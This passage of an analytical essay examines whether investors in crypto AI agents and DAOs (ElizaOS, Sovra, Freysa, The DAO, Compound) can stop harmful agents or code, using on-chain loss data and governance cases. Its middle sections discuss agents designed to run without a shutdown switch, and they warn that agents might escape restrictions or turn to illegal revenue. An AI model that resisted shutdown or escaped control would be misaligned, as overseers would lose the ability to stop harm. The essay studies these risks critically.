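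| Virtuals: income | A share of the agent's revenue | Sell the token, perhaps for more after a buyback |
| Virtuals: votes | Governance rights over the agent | Vote in the agent's DAO after staking a share of its trading pool; vote on the platform after locking VIRTUAL |
| Virtuals: keys, code and hosting | Co-ownership of the agent | Nothing directly: the developer configures the agent, and Virtuals hosts it |

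### Who was doing the trading?

Yu and colleagues studied what these agents did and how their investors fared. Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Their employers would benefit if the sector recovered, and they interpret its poor results as signs of an immature market rather than a flawed model. The numbers are easier to trust than this interpretation because they come from public blockchain records and reflect poorly on the sector.

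The study began with more than 1,900 crypto projects that were tagged as AI in market databases. Of these, 1,035 met its definition of an investment agent: they worked with blockchain-based finance, existed mainly for investing and were marketed as using AI, whether or not they did. Yu and colleagues then picked ten large projects of different types rather than a random sample. Only three of the ten traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies such as staking, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

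Four of the ten had public wallets, so anyone could see their transactions. Even then, Yu and colleagues couldn't establish whether the software had made the trades or a person had signed them by hand. A blockchain records that a wallet sent money, but not who or what decided to send it. Anyone can read the ElizaOS code, but trading is an optional plugin, and a particular agent's settings aren't public.

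In interviews, the ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on their platform were basic connections to other services and that few could carry out advanced trades.

An investor who wants to stop harmful trades needs to know whether to switch off a program or remove a person, and the public record doesn't show which.

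### What happened to the money

In the second part of the study, Yu and colleagues examined 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain and the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. They left out Virtuals agents because investors there have to buy VIRTUAL first, which makes it hard to tell which agent they were backing. The loss figures therefore don't cover Virtuals.

The researchers calculated each wallet's profit from its daily balances. They counted a rise in the balance as a purchase at that day's price and a fall as a sale of the oldest tokens. For example, if a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and 100 more at $2, then sells 100 at $1.50, it makes $50 on the sale. If the price then drops to 10 cents, the remaining tokens, which cost $200, are worth $10, and the wallet has lost $140 overall.

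By the end of February 2026 the holders had collectively lost $191.7 million, while the treasuries were still ahead by $34.3 million. Much of the treasuries' gain was unrealised, and they held a lot of small, thinly traded tokens, which they might not have been able to sell at the listed price.

The sums that moved between investors were much larger than their collective loss. The most successful 1% of profitable wallets (2,590) took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. This implies that the winners made about $2.2 billion and the losers lost about $2.4 billion, an average of roughly $4,200 for each of the 575,246 losing wallets.

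Most of the net loss also came from one project, Aiccelerate DAO. It had fewer than 10,000 holders, with an average loss of $16,614, or about $166 million in total. By the same calculation, holders of ai16z, by far the largest project, had a net loss of about $4.5 million, because the early winners' profits nearly offset everyone else's losses.

Some of these losses may not be real. The method can't distinguish a purchase from a gift, so someone whose free tokens fell in price counts as having lost money. One Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million. It could belong to an unlucky investor, or it could hold an insider's allocation, valued as if its owner had paid the market price.

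The median ai16z wallet lost $3.93, which suggests that many investors either never had much at stake or sold near the price they paid. Anyone with only a few dollars at stake would have had little reason to monitor the agent.

The market has shrunk since then but is still substantial. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 979 AI agent tokens worth $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026. Infrastructure projects such as computing networks accounted for three-quarters of that value, and the top tenth of tokens accounted for 91.1%. Of the 275 tokens the paper tracked from April 2025, 195 were still trading seventeen months later, and the group as a whole had lost 36.4% of its value.

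### The end of the ElizaOS token

On 20 April 2026 an investor in Spain, Gorka Pikabea, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York against Walters, Eliza Labs and others. ClaimDepot's summary of the complaint describes two main grievances. One was that people had been operating the supposedly autonomous agent. The other was the token swap, in which 40% of the new supply allegedly went to insiders, including 15% to undisclosed private investors and 10% to the team.

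The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets that had lost money, but by Yu and colleagues' figures, about 215,000 ai16z wallets had losses. Two days after the filing, a core developer defended Walters in the project's Discord and guessed that lawyers had told the team to say nothing in public (ElizaOS, 2026).

The case never reached a ruling on these claims. In August, The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reported that Walters had settled by handing over the remaining treasury and available funds. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. The article doesn't give the amount. Yu and colleagues had found $138,957 in the agent's treasury the previous November, down from a peak of nearly $23 million, though the foundation may have had other assets.

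Walters also announced that the foundation was closing and that the token would receive no more buybacks or other support. "I am starting over, since I own the IP," Walters wrote, promising never to associate Eliza with a token again. The code is open source, so former holders can copy it like anyone else. But they had no say in what happened to the project, and their tokens gave them no claim on whatever Walters builds next.

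The lawsuit is the one clear instance of ElizaOS investors forcing the project to act. It came 18 months after the launch and was about their own losses rather than anything the agent had done to outsiders. Its central allegation, that insiders had been in control all along, remains untested. If that is true, somebody could have stopped the agent at any time, but the holders didn't know who to ask.

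### A theft at AIXBT

AIXBT is an agent on Virtuals that posts trading tips. In March 2025, an attacker got into the dashboard its developers used to run it and had the agent send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The lead developer, who goes by rxbt, said the team had since moved the agent to new servers, replaced its keys and paused access to the dashboard.

AIXBT had 421,080 holders that November, according to Yu and colleagues. The developers didn't need the holders' approval for any of their steps, and there is no sign that the holders took part. A vote would have been too slow anyway. The theft is also weak evidence of whether investors would give up income to protect other people, because the money came from the agent's own wallet and nobody on its side stood to gain by letting the thief continue.

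### No vote to stop an agent

There is no known vote by token holders to pause or retire an agent at ElizaOS, Virtuals, Botto or Olas, a network for running and co-owning agents. Virtuals alone has thousands of agents, so token holders of a small one may have held such a vote without attracting attention. Botto's members have voted to expand their agent's powers, letting it choose a work of its own every week.

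This absence isn't evidence that holders were protecting their income. ElizaOS investors apparently had no binding vote, and no one could verify who was making the trades. On Virtuals, voting is possible but takes extra steps, and it isn't clear that a vote could switch off an agent the company hosts.

### Watching the price instead of the agent

Investors who expect to profit by reselling a token have little reason to follow what the agent does unless its conduct affects the price, which in this market it mostly didn't. Yu and colleagues found that token prices for most of the ElizaOS agents peaked within a few weeks of each other, around the start of 2025, even though the agents held different assets. An agent's treasury usually peaked in value later than its token did.

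Investors' returns also diverged from their agents' results. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury made money while its holders lost heavily, whereas Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders profited. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a peak market value of $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244, so its investors would have learned almost nothing about their likely returns by studying its trades.

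ai16z provides a rough test of whether buyers cared who was in charge. Six days after the launch, according to the complaint, the news site Protos reported that humans were operating the agent. The project's value was then somewhere below $100 million. Over the next ten weeks it rose to more than $2.6 billion. Many buyers probably never saw the report, and others may have assumed that the agent would become autonomous later, as the project had promised. Either way, the news that the fund's central claim was doubtful didn't stop people from buying.

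The founder of DAOs.fun, who goes by baoskee, reached a similar view and stopped launching new funds in April 2026. Baoskee explained that most users only wanted to speculate and that fund managers had been selling their own tokens after raising money. But at least one user in the ElizaOS log from November 2025 asked for more transparency in tracking what the agents were doing, even after the price had collapsed.

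Resale can also make a pause more expensive for the person voting on it. Suppose someone owns $10,000 of an agent's tokens, which pay 1% a month. A month's pause costs them $100 in income. If news of the pause also cuts the token price by 30%, they lose another $3,000 on paper. A holder who plans to stay for years might ignore a temporary fall, but one who plans to sell next week has a strong reason to vote against the pause, or to sell before anyone proposes it.

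Large holders face the biggest losses of this kind. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of conflicts between large and small token holders, warns that open trading may let large investors accumulate enough votes to influence decisions for short-term gain, which small holders can't do individually.

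## Agents built to run without an owner's switch

ElizaOS investors fared badly partly because other people controlled the project. To prevent anyone from taking the money or changing the plan, some developers propose the drastic remedy of an agent that no person controls, which, if they succeeded, would also prevent anyone from stopping the agent.

### Sovra

Eigen Labs, which builds blockchain infrastructure, launched the AI cartoonist Sovra in February 2026. Sovra looks for news on X, draws cartoons attacking the closed practices of big technology companies, and posts them. Every six hours it auctions a commission, with checks meant to reject malicious requests.

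*Sovra*, the launch post from EigenCloud (Eigen Labs' cloud service), calls earlier agents puppets because their owners held the passwords and could rewrite their instructions. It argues that investors can bet on an agent rather than its operator only if people can verify what code the agent runs and outsiders cannot see its internal data. The post's third condition is "unstoppability", meaning that the agent can keep running without relying on a human to hold the keys, approve each step or run the only server.

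Sovra runs in a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed-off processor that ai16z had promised. The environment issues certificates that show what code is running, but not who can turn the machine off. The launch post's roadmap still listed "renouncing ownership" as a future step, along with time delays on upgrades and having Sovra pay for its own computing.

EigenCloud has since reported in *Building for the Agentic Era* that Sovra now pays for its computing and controls its social media credentials, but manages its treasury "within the boundaries set by its developer". In *From wallet to company*, EigenCloud describes Sovra as financially self-sustaining, but calls today's agents "rough prototypes". None of the three posts gives figures for revenue or costs.

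The setup instructions in a public copy of Sovra's code give whoever deploys the agent one-line commands to stop it, restart it and replace its software. Unless the developers have since given up access to those commands, they could stop Sovra within minutes if it published a defamatory cartoon, without waiting for a vote like Botto's. Sovra also depends on Anthropic's Claude for reasoning, Google's Gemini for images and X for an audience, and any of those companies could cut it off.

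Sovra has no token, so nobody has yet bought a share of it. EigenCloud plans to auction rights to its revenue once it earns more than it spends. It also plans to let people bet on whether a proposed code change would increase the agent's finances, following or intelligence by, say, 25%, and to adopt the changes that the betting favours. All three goals serve the single objective of survival. Somebody who wanted to pause Sovra because it was hurting people would have to persuade the bettors that a pause would help it meet one of those goals.

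### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Truth Terminal, one of the "puppets", is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey built on an open-source model. In October 2024 crypto traders responded to the bot's posts on X by creating a token called GOAT. The tokens allocated to the bot were soon worth more than $1 million, and some people called it the first AI millionaire.

Ayrey was fairly open about being involved. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* introduces Ayrey as the "human operator", and in the interview Ayrey describes choosing among branches of the model's output. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reported that Ayrey managed the wallet, so at that time one person could have stopped both the posts and the spending. GOAT's holders apparently couldn't, since traders had created the token around a bot they didn't run.

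Freysa began as a game in which developers gave an agent control of a prize pool and charged people to try to talk it into paying out. By the end, a message cost $444.36, and 195 players had sent 482 messages, according to Willison in *0xfreysa/agent*. The winner took about $45,000. This player convinced Freysa that it was accepting a donation, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The game showed that software could make a payment decision without a person's approval, but not that people were unable to intervene. Because a player tricked the agent into paying, the game is also evidence against leaving such decisions to it.

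Freysa's developers have since released tools for building "sovereign" agents. Freysa's *nitriding-agent* describes an agent whose private key nobody else can access, and onchainlu, in *Freysa*, reports that the agent's keys stay sealed inside the processor. But Freysa's *Unleash Your Sovereign Agent* includes a command that lets the server's operator shut down the sealed environment. Moving the agent's secrets to a new machine can require approval from a set number of committee members. If the design works, the operator can stop the agent but can't spend its money.

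TEE_HEE, another experiment, posted on X from an account whose password its developers had arranged not to know. They could still "simply pull the power plug", as Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* acknowledges, and the software would reveal the password to an administrator after seven days.

Stopping an agent and taking its money are separate powers, and a developer can give up one while keeping the other. But if the only key to a wallet is inside a sealed machine, shutting that machine down permanently could leave the wallet's funds inaccessible, which makes a shutdown much more expensive for investors than a pause.

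### What a wallet adds

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group, released the survey in June 2026, and more than two dozen researchers contributed to it, according to the University of Bern.

They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An AI system has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. A program has "execution autonomy" if people can't tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It lets software make payments without asking a person each time, but ordinary financial systems can do that too, and the operator can still turn off the server.

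The same survey warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets and social media accounts. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions. Allen and colleagues point out that a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised system may have no operator to do either, and blockchain payments are final. A bad reputation offers little protection, because the agent acquires it after doing the damage. They describe reliably detecting and shutting down such agents as an open research question.

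Sovra, Truth Terminal, Freysa and TEE_HEE all have wallets, and somebody could apparently have switched off each of them. This is consistent with the survey's warning, because the danger it describes would come from removing the remaining switches. Investors could end up paying for that removal.

### Three ways to divide the money

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider how the money might flow. Their subject is an agent that pays its own way, and the first condition is that it breaks even:

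E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends on AI models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that falls short needs a sponsor, who can end it by no longer paying. Breaking even removes the sponsor's hold but not the host's: a company that runs the agent's only server can still shut it down, however rich it is.

Qu and colleagues then imagine an agent that launches copies of itself and describe three arrangements for the copies' earnings. Suppose there are ten copies, each earning $1,000 a month and spending $600.

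- With *independent wallets*, each copy keeps its own $400 surplus. The developer receives nothing and has no financial control.
- With a *shared wallet*, all revenue goes into one account that the developer set up, and all the copies pay their bills from it. The developer can take the $4,000 monthly surplus, or empty the account and leave all ten unable to pay for their servers.
- Under *taxation*, each copy has a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to a second wallet, shared with the developer, once its savings reach a threshold. If the threshold is $2,000 and the rate is half, the developer eventually gets $2,000 a month. Emptying the second wallet wouldn't stop anything, because each copy would still have its savings and its income.

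The developer can control the copies through the shared wallet because they need the money in it, but this control is slow, since the copies can keep running until a bill falls due. An investor who bought a share of the wallet's income would have no say unless the developer granted one. Under taxation, even the developer has a right to income but almost no right of control.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxation arrangements to appear first because they pay the people who build the agents. A developer who has covered the cost of launching an agent will usually want a return, and fully independent copies don't provide one. This prediction is based on incentives and hasn't yet been tested in practice. Qu and colleagues add that some people may release independent agents as experiments, just as the creators of Bitcoin and the GNU software project weren't primarily seeking profit.

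### The case for giving up the switch, and against it

Investors' best argument is that whoever can stop or change an agent can also exploit its owners. EigenCloud points out that most tokens have only a loose connection to the business behind them. If the founders leave or sell up, the holders may be left with nothing, which is roughly what happened at ElizaOS. An agent that really controlled its own accounts, code and brand would take those assets out of the founders' control. The problem EigenCloud describes is real, though the company has an interest in the argument because it sells the infrastructure for building such agents.

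Qu and colleagues add a second advantage. An agent that depends less on any one platform should earn more over the long run, because platforms can suspend its account, limit its access or change their rules. But suspending an account is also one of the main ways to stop an agent that is defrauding people, so investors can't easily protect an agent from arbitrary suspensions without also protecting it from deserved ones.

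The protection is incomplete. Sovra takes payment in USDC, a digital dollar, and Allen and colleagues note that USDC's issuer, Circle, freezes tokens to comply with sanctions. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should make it possible to freeze or seize an agent's funds, and should keep some liability for people who enable or benefit from its deployment. Such measures reduce what an investor gains from an agent that no individual controls.

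Giving up the switch puts the investors' own money at risk. If a trading agent develops a fault, nobody can halt it before it loses everything or recover the payments it has made. Outsiders have even less protection. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that these technologies create new ways for AI to do harm and call for research on preventing it. (Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, so the two warnings aren't independent.) Qu and colleagues worry that an agent looking for steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended that. It could then easily cover its own costs, so nobody could stop it by cutting off its funding.

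### When would owners pay for an agent they can't stop?

Whether holders want a switch depends on whether they trust the controller or the software less, and on who pays when the software goes wrong. Suppose an agent is worth $2 million and its holders have limited liability. Each year there is a 10% chance that whoever controls the agent takes everything, which costs the holders an average of $200,000 a year. There is also a 5% chance each year that the agent starts to cause $10 million of harm, which a working switch would prevent.

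The holders bear at most $2 million of that harm, so the switch saves them an average of $100,000 a year, ignoring the income lost during a pause. Without a controller, selfish holders would gain $100,000 a year, while outsiders would lose $400,000.

Small changes reverse the holders' choice. They would keep the switch if they were liable for the whole $10 million, because it would then save them $500,000 a year. They would also keep it if the chance of theft were 1%, because theft would then cost them only $20,000. If all the harm fell on outsiders, the switch would be worth nothing to the holders, and even a slight risk of theft would be enough to make them give it up.

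Suppose each holder would pay a tenth of a cent to spare outsiders a dollar of harm, whatever the size of their stake. Keeping the switch is then worth $400 a year to each holder. Giving up the switch is worth $1,000 to a 1% holder but only $10 to a 0.01% holder, so small holders would want to keep it.

Investors probably wouldn't get to choose whether an agent has an owner's switch, because the developer decides before selling the first token. An investor who objects can only decline to buy, which leaves the agent to people who don't mind. If Hart and Zingales are right that shareholders feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, those who do buy may feel little responsibility for the missing switch.

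The calculation also assumes that the person with the switch can take the agent's money. A committee that could pause the agent but not touch its funds would remove most of the risk of theft and still protect everyone else. Its members could threaten to pause the agent unless the holders paid them, but a pause that expired automatically, like Lido's, would limit the damage. Allen and colleagues also discuss automatic safeguards, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it spends unusually fast. These could stop a runaway trading agent, but not harm that involves no unusual spending, such as publishing a defamatory cartoon.

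If such a committee is available, honest investors have little reason to pay extra for an agent that nobody can stop. Investors gain the most from such an agent when it makes its money from something a responsible committee would stop. Others may want to avoid control in the hope of reducing their legal liability.

Either way, giving up the switch in advance makes owners' motives harder to judge. When the agent does harm, they can truthfully say that they have no way to stop it, even if they bought it for that reason. Evidence of what they wanted would have to come from the time of purchase, for example whether buyers paid more for an agent without a switch than for a similar one with a pause committee. That comparison can't be made for Sovra or TEE_HEE, because neither has a token to price.

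## The DAO and Compound: owners who could not stop their own code in time

Holders can lack a usable switch even when nobody meant to take it away. The DAO in 2016 and Compound in 2021 were programs that held large sums under the control of token votes, and faulty code let people take money they had no right to. The losses fell mainly on the holders, so the model's own-loss share was close to 1. Nearly every holder had a reason to want the program stopped, but the rules gave them no quick way to stop it.

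### Voting in The DAO

The DAO, which shares its name with the whole class of organisations, was an investment fund without managers. The company Slock.it wrote it as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the four weeks from 30 April 2016, it raised about 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund. The projects would pay profits back to The DAO, and token holders could share these out or reinvest them.

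*A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) describes The DAO's rules for funding proposals. A vote lasted at least 14 days and counted only if the holders of enough tokens voted, from 20% of tokens for a small request to 53% for a very large one. Any five of the eleven "curators" could decide which addresses could receive money, but their job was only to keep out malicious proposals.

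Anyone who voted for or against a proposal could not sell their tokens or start to withdraw until voting closed. Withdrawing was also slow. A holder had to propose a new fund, wait seven days, move their share into it and wait another 27 days for it to open before they could vote to pay themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later estimated that the whole process took about 46 days.

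The lock-up discouraged people from voting "no". Suppose a holder's tokens are worth 100 ether, and a bad proposal would waste a fifth of the fund. A holder who starts withdrawing at once keeps all 100. One who votes "no" keeps 100 if the proposal fails but only 80 if it passes. On this proposal alone, voting "no" can never leave a holder better off than withdrawing. The lock-up doesn't deter supporters in the same way, because they want to stay in and see the project funded.

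Mark and colleagues therefore expected "yes" votes to come in early, while opponents waited to see whether they could win. A large investor could exploit this by adding many "yes" votes at the last minute. One investor already had 7.7% of all votes, more than three-quarters of the votes needed to pass a small proposal at minimum turnout. Besides free riding, opponents had another reason to abstain, because voting took away their ability to leave.

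### Three weeks of warnings

On 27 May 2016, Mark and colleagues published their call for the curators to stop approving proposals until somebody had improved the code. They had considered asking the token holders to impose the moratorium by vote, but holders would have had to vote down every proposal, and the rules discouraged voting no. Holders could also have elected new curators, but nobody knew how many tokens belonged to inactive owners, so the vote might not have reached the required turnout.

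The blog version, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), recommended adding instant withdrawal and a grace period after each vote, during which people who disliked the result could leave before The DAO paid out the money.

In *Proposal #5*, ChristophM (2016) drafted a moratorium for the holders to vote on. It would have suspended proposals until The DAO could move its money to a repaired contract, gradually and through several votes. The page dates from 2 June. A 14-day vote that opened that day would have closed on 16 June, the day before the theft began, and the repair itself would have needed at least one more vote.

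The rules did not cause all of this delay. A co-author of the call recalled in Fortune (2026) that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned as early as August 2014 about the type of flaw the thief used. But R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance* reports that on 12 June 2016, Slock.it's Stephan Tual assured holders that a newly discovered bug of this kind put no funds at risk. Many holders probably thought they had nothing to stop until the ether started leaving, which anyone could see.

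### The theft and the rescue

The thief exploited the withdrawal process. The contract sent a departing holder's ether before recording the payment, so a program could collect the same share many times by requesting it again while the first payment was still going through. The thief took about 3.6 million ether this way, almost a third of the fund. The moratorium that Mark and colleagues wanted probably would not have prevented the theft, because withdrawals didn't need the curators' approval.

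Holders could not vote quickly enough to stop a theft that took hours, but the thief also had to follow the withdrawal rules. The stolen ether went into a new fund that stayed closed for 27 days, and paying it out would require another vote lasting at least 14 days. These rules, which also made it hard for honest investors to leave, gave everyone else time to respond. Volunteers used the same flaw as the thief to move most of the remaining ether out of the thief's reach, without waiting for holders to authorise it.

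Holders recovered the stolen ether only because people changed Ethereum itself. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to new software that moved it into a contract from which holders could claim refunds. Some users refused to switch and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic.

Before the change, ether owners could vote in an informal poll that weighted each response by the person's holdings. About 87% of the vote, measured in ether, favoured the rescue, but the votes represented only about 4.5 million ether, or 5.5% of the supply. The poll was open to all ether owners, whether or not they had invested in The DAO.

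Few investors can count on a rescue like this. The DAO held around 15% of all ether, so its failure was a problem for the whole network. Nobody is likely to rewrite a blockchain to save a trading agent with $2 million.

In July 2017 the SEC published its investigation, which concluded that the votes had not given holders meaningful control. Curators chose which proposals reached a vote, and holders often lacked the information to judge them. The holders were also numerous, scattered and mostly anonymous, so they struggled to organise. As evidence, the SEC pointed out that they could not deal with the theft without help from Slock.it and others.

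Means had described the shareholders of large American companies in similar terms in 1931. But the SEC was deciding whether the tokens were securities under US law, which depends partly on whether investors rely on other people's efforts. Its conclusion about The DAO may not apply to every token vote.

### Compound's faulty update

Compound is a lending program on Ethereum. It rewards its lenders and borrowers with COMP, a token that in 2021 gave holders votes but no claim on the program's income. Holders still had a financial reason to care how much COMP it gave away, since giving away too much tends to lower the token's price.

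On 21 September 2021, a developer submitted Proposal 62 to change how Compound calculated these rewards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*. The voting platform Tally reported in its newsletter that several community members checked the proposal. Holders approved it by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September. The change contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

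People noticed within hours but had no way to stop the distribution. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, wrote that there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution", in a post that appears in CryptoNewz's *DeFi Money Market Compound Overpays Millions in COMP Rewards in Possible Exploit* (2021). Any change would take seven days. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) describes a wait of about two days before voting opens, three days of voting, and two more days before a successful proposal takes effect.

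The faulty contract held 280,000 COMP, which Leshner thought was the most users could take. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) valued that amount at $80 million. But on 3 October, somebody used a function open to anyone to add roughly 200,000 COMP to the contract. By then the holders could see the problem, but they still had no way to close the contract.

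Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) records that, within hours of the bug's discovery, a contributor called Arr00 submitted Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. It won 87% of the vote, but Arr00 withdrew it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs that relied on claiming COMP. A second fix, Proposal 64, avoided this problem, passed by 1,037,107 votes to none, and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

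The argument over the first fix, Proposal 63, explains little of the delay, since even that fix could not have taken effect much before 6 October. There is also little sign that voters wanted the payouts to continue, though some of the 162,221 votes against Proposal 63 may have come from people who had benefited from the bug. Index Coop's *MGC Decision, COMP-63 & COMP-64* records that its voting committee opposed the first fix because of the damage to other programs, then backed the second unanimously. Turnout also rose from 7% of all COMP on the faulty update to 12% on the first fix.

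Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP, according to Compound Digest's figures, and returned 163,000 of them. Another 130,000 were still in the contract when the fix arrived. Nobody took them, but Tom's Hardware's total of $162 million seems to include them. The 200,000 tokens still missing in mid-October were worth about $57 million at the first night's price. Messias and colleagues put the loss at $50 million.

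Leshner could only ask for the money back. Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, reported that Leshner pleaded with recipients and threatened those who refused. A later proposal, number 65, would record what each user owed but included no way to collect it.

Compound is the clearer example of owners who were unable to stop their code in time. Its holders knew about the problem within hours, voted overwhelmingly to fix it, and had suitable code ready before the fix could take effect.

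### What the delay is for

| | The DAO, 2016 | Compound, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | About 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund | About 363,000 COMP, worth some $104 million |
| Fastest possible vote | 14 days, with further votes to move the money | 7 days |
| What ended the problem | A change to Ethereum, after 33 days | Replacement code, after 9 days |
| What came back | Nearly everything | 163,000 COMP by mid-October |

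Botto's minimum of 12 days falls between the two. Holders accept delays like these because someone who buys enough tokens can vote to pay themselves. If the result took effect at once, the other holders would find out too late to stop it.

Compound came close to this in 2024. A group called the Golden Boys proposed that Compound send 499,000 COMP, worth $24 million, to a vault the group controlled. According to Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce*, the group's leader had bought $4.5 million worth of COMP and used it to vote. The first two attempts failed, and the third passed with 52% of the vote.

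*Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* estimates that the payment would have given the group 1.1 million votes, and no vote had drawn a million since December 2022. Most of the other large holders were exchanges and investment firms that didn't take part. But the money had not yet moved, and other holders used the time to negotiate a truce that cancelled the plan. Blockworks reports that these holders had also been trying to introduce a further two-day delay on payments, but dropped the proposal as part of the deal.

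A delay only helps if somebody spots the problem and has the power to act on it. Proposal 62 was public for eight days, and nobody found the bug. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, point out that the waiting period after a vote doesn't prevent an unsafe change unless somebody can cancel it before it takes effect. They also note that Compound's repair had to go through the same process that had approved the fault.

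The rules can treat decisions differently, though. It makes sense to wait before spending money or replacing code, because either can do permanent damage, but a temporary stop is easier to undo and can happen faster. Mark and colleagues' two repairs for The DAO followed this logic by adding a delay before spending and removing the delay before leaving. Emergency committees like Lido's follow it by pausing code quickly. The emergency committee of Aave, another lending program, paused some of its markets when a vulnerability was discovered in November 2023.

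Stopping code quickly can also hurt people. Proposal 63 would have protected Compound's holders but hurt anyone who relied on programs built on top of Compound. A committee able to stop the code instantly would have had to weigh that tradeoff in an hour rather than a week.

Limits on how much a program can pay out help even when nobody is watching. For the first few days at Compound, only the contract's balance capped the loss. If the contract had held a week's rewards instead of 280,000 COMP, Compound would have lost much less during the same seven-day wait.

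### How many holders vote

Turnout is low in many token votes. Madhwal and colleagues examined 54 DAOs in October 2026 and found that recent proposals in the median DAO drew votes equal to 4.3% of all tokens. Botto's vote on *BIP-96* was typical, at 3.25%. The DAO would have needed about twelve times the median turnout to spend a large part of its money.

Voting power is also highly concentrated. Holders can often have a delegate vote on their behalf. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had about 42% of all delegated votes and the ten largest had 98%. For 38 DAOs, Madhwal and colleagues could calculate how many delegates it took to meet the minimum turnout. In 24 of them, the largest delegate alone was enough. They caution that meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee winning the vote, and that large delegates don't necessarily act together.

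In another 11 DAOs, the minimum number of votes needed to pass a proposal was higher than all the delegated votes combined. Their holders have a formal right of control, but until more of them delegate, a motion to stop a harmful agent would fail even if every delegate supported it.

These figures cover only DAOs that vote on a blockchain and have a token with a market price. More than half had not completed a vote in the previous year, so some may be nearly abandoned. But Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found similar concentration in 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

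Sometimes those large holders are insiders. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of 872 DAOs found that in 7.5% of them, developers, administrators and other contributors had enough votes to decide the outcome by themselves.

Concentration can make a rescue easier, because fewer people have to agree. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) reports that an average of 3.25 voters was enough for a Compound proposal to reach the minimum turnout and pass. A few voters might have agreed on a fix the night of the bug, but the rules would still have required a week's wait. For Compound's small holders, voting was rarely worth the money. Messias and colleagues found that casting a vote cost $7.88 on average in transaction fees, close to the $10 assumed in the model, and as much as $294.

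Turnout can also be low because some owners are unable to vote. Many DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting. Pahari and colleagues found that in these DAOs, an average of only 21% of tokens in circulation were registered, with 19% at Compound and 34% at Botto. Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges or in lending programs, where their owners often can't vote. If such a DAO failed to stop something harmful, some of its owners would have been unable to vote even if they wanted to stop it.

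Other owners give up their votes in exchange for income. Curve, Balancer, Angle and Frax, which run exchanges or issue currencies, share profits with holders who lock up their tokens, and pay more for longer locks. The maximum lock is one year at Balancer and four years at the others. Rather than wait that long, many holders hand their tokens to an intermediary such as Convex, which locks them and collects the profits. The intermediary gets the votes and gives holders a replacement token that they can trade freely and that pays most of the income.

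By September 2025, intermediaries of this kind had 53% of the voting power at Curve, 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer, and Convex alone had 46% at Frax. The token holders who used them had started with both income and control, and gave up control to keep the income and the freedom to sell. If one of these programs began to do harm, an intermediary that takes a cut of the profits would have the votes to stop it.

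## THORChain: the same owners, the same switch, two different decisions

Compound's holders had to wait more than a week to stop a program that was giving away their own tokens. The operators of THORChain, a network for swapping currencies between blockchains, can stop it within minutes. They closed it for five weeks in 2026 after a thief robbed one of its vaults. Twice, when thieves used the network to swap money stolen elsewhere, the operators left it open and collected the fees.

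### How operators earn money and how they stop the network

Someone who wants to turn ether into bitcoin sends the ether to one of THORChain's vaults, and the network pays out bitcoin. The bitcoin comes from liquidity providers, who deposit currencies in return for part of the fees. About 100 node operators run the computers that process the swaps. Each holds a fragment of a vault's key, and a group of operators must sign every payment together.

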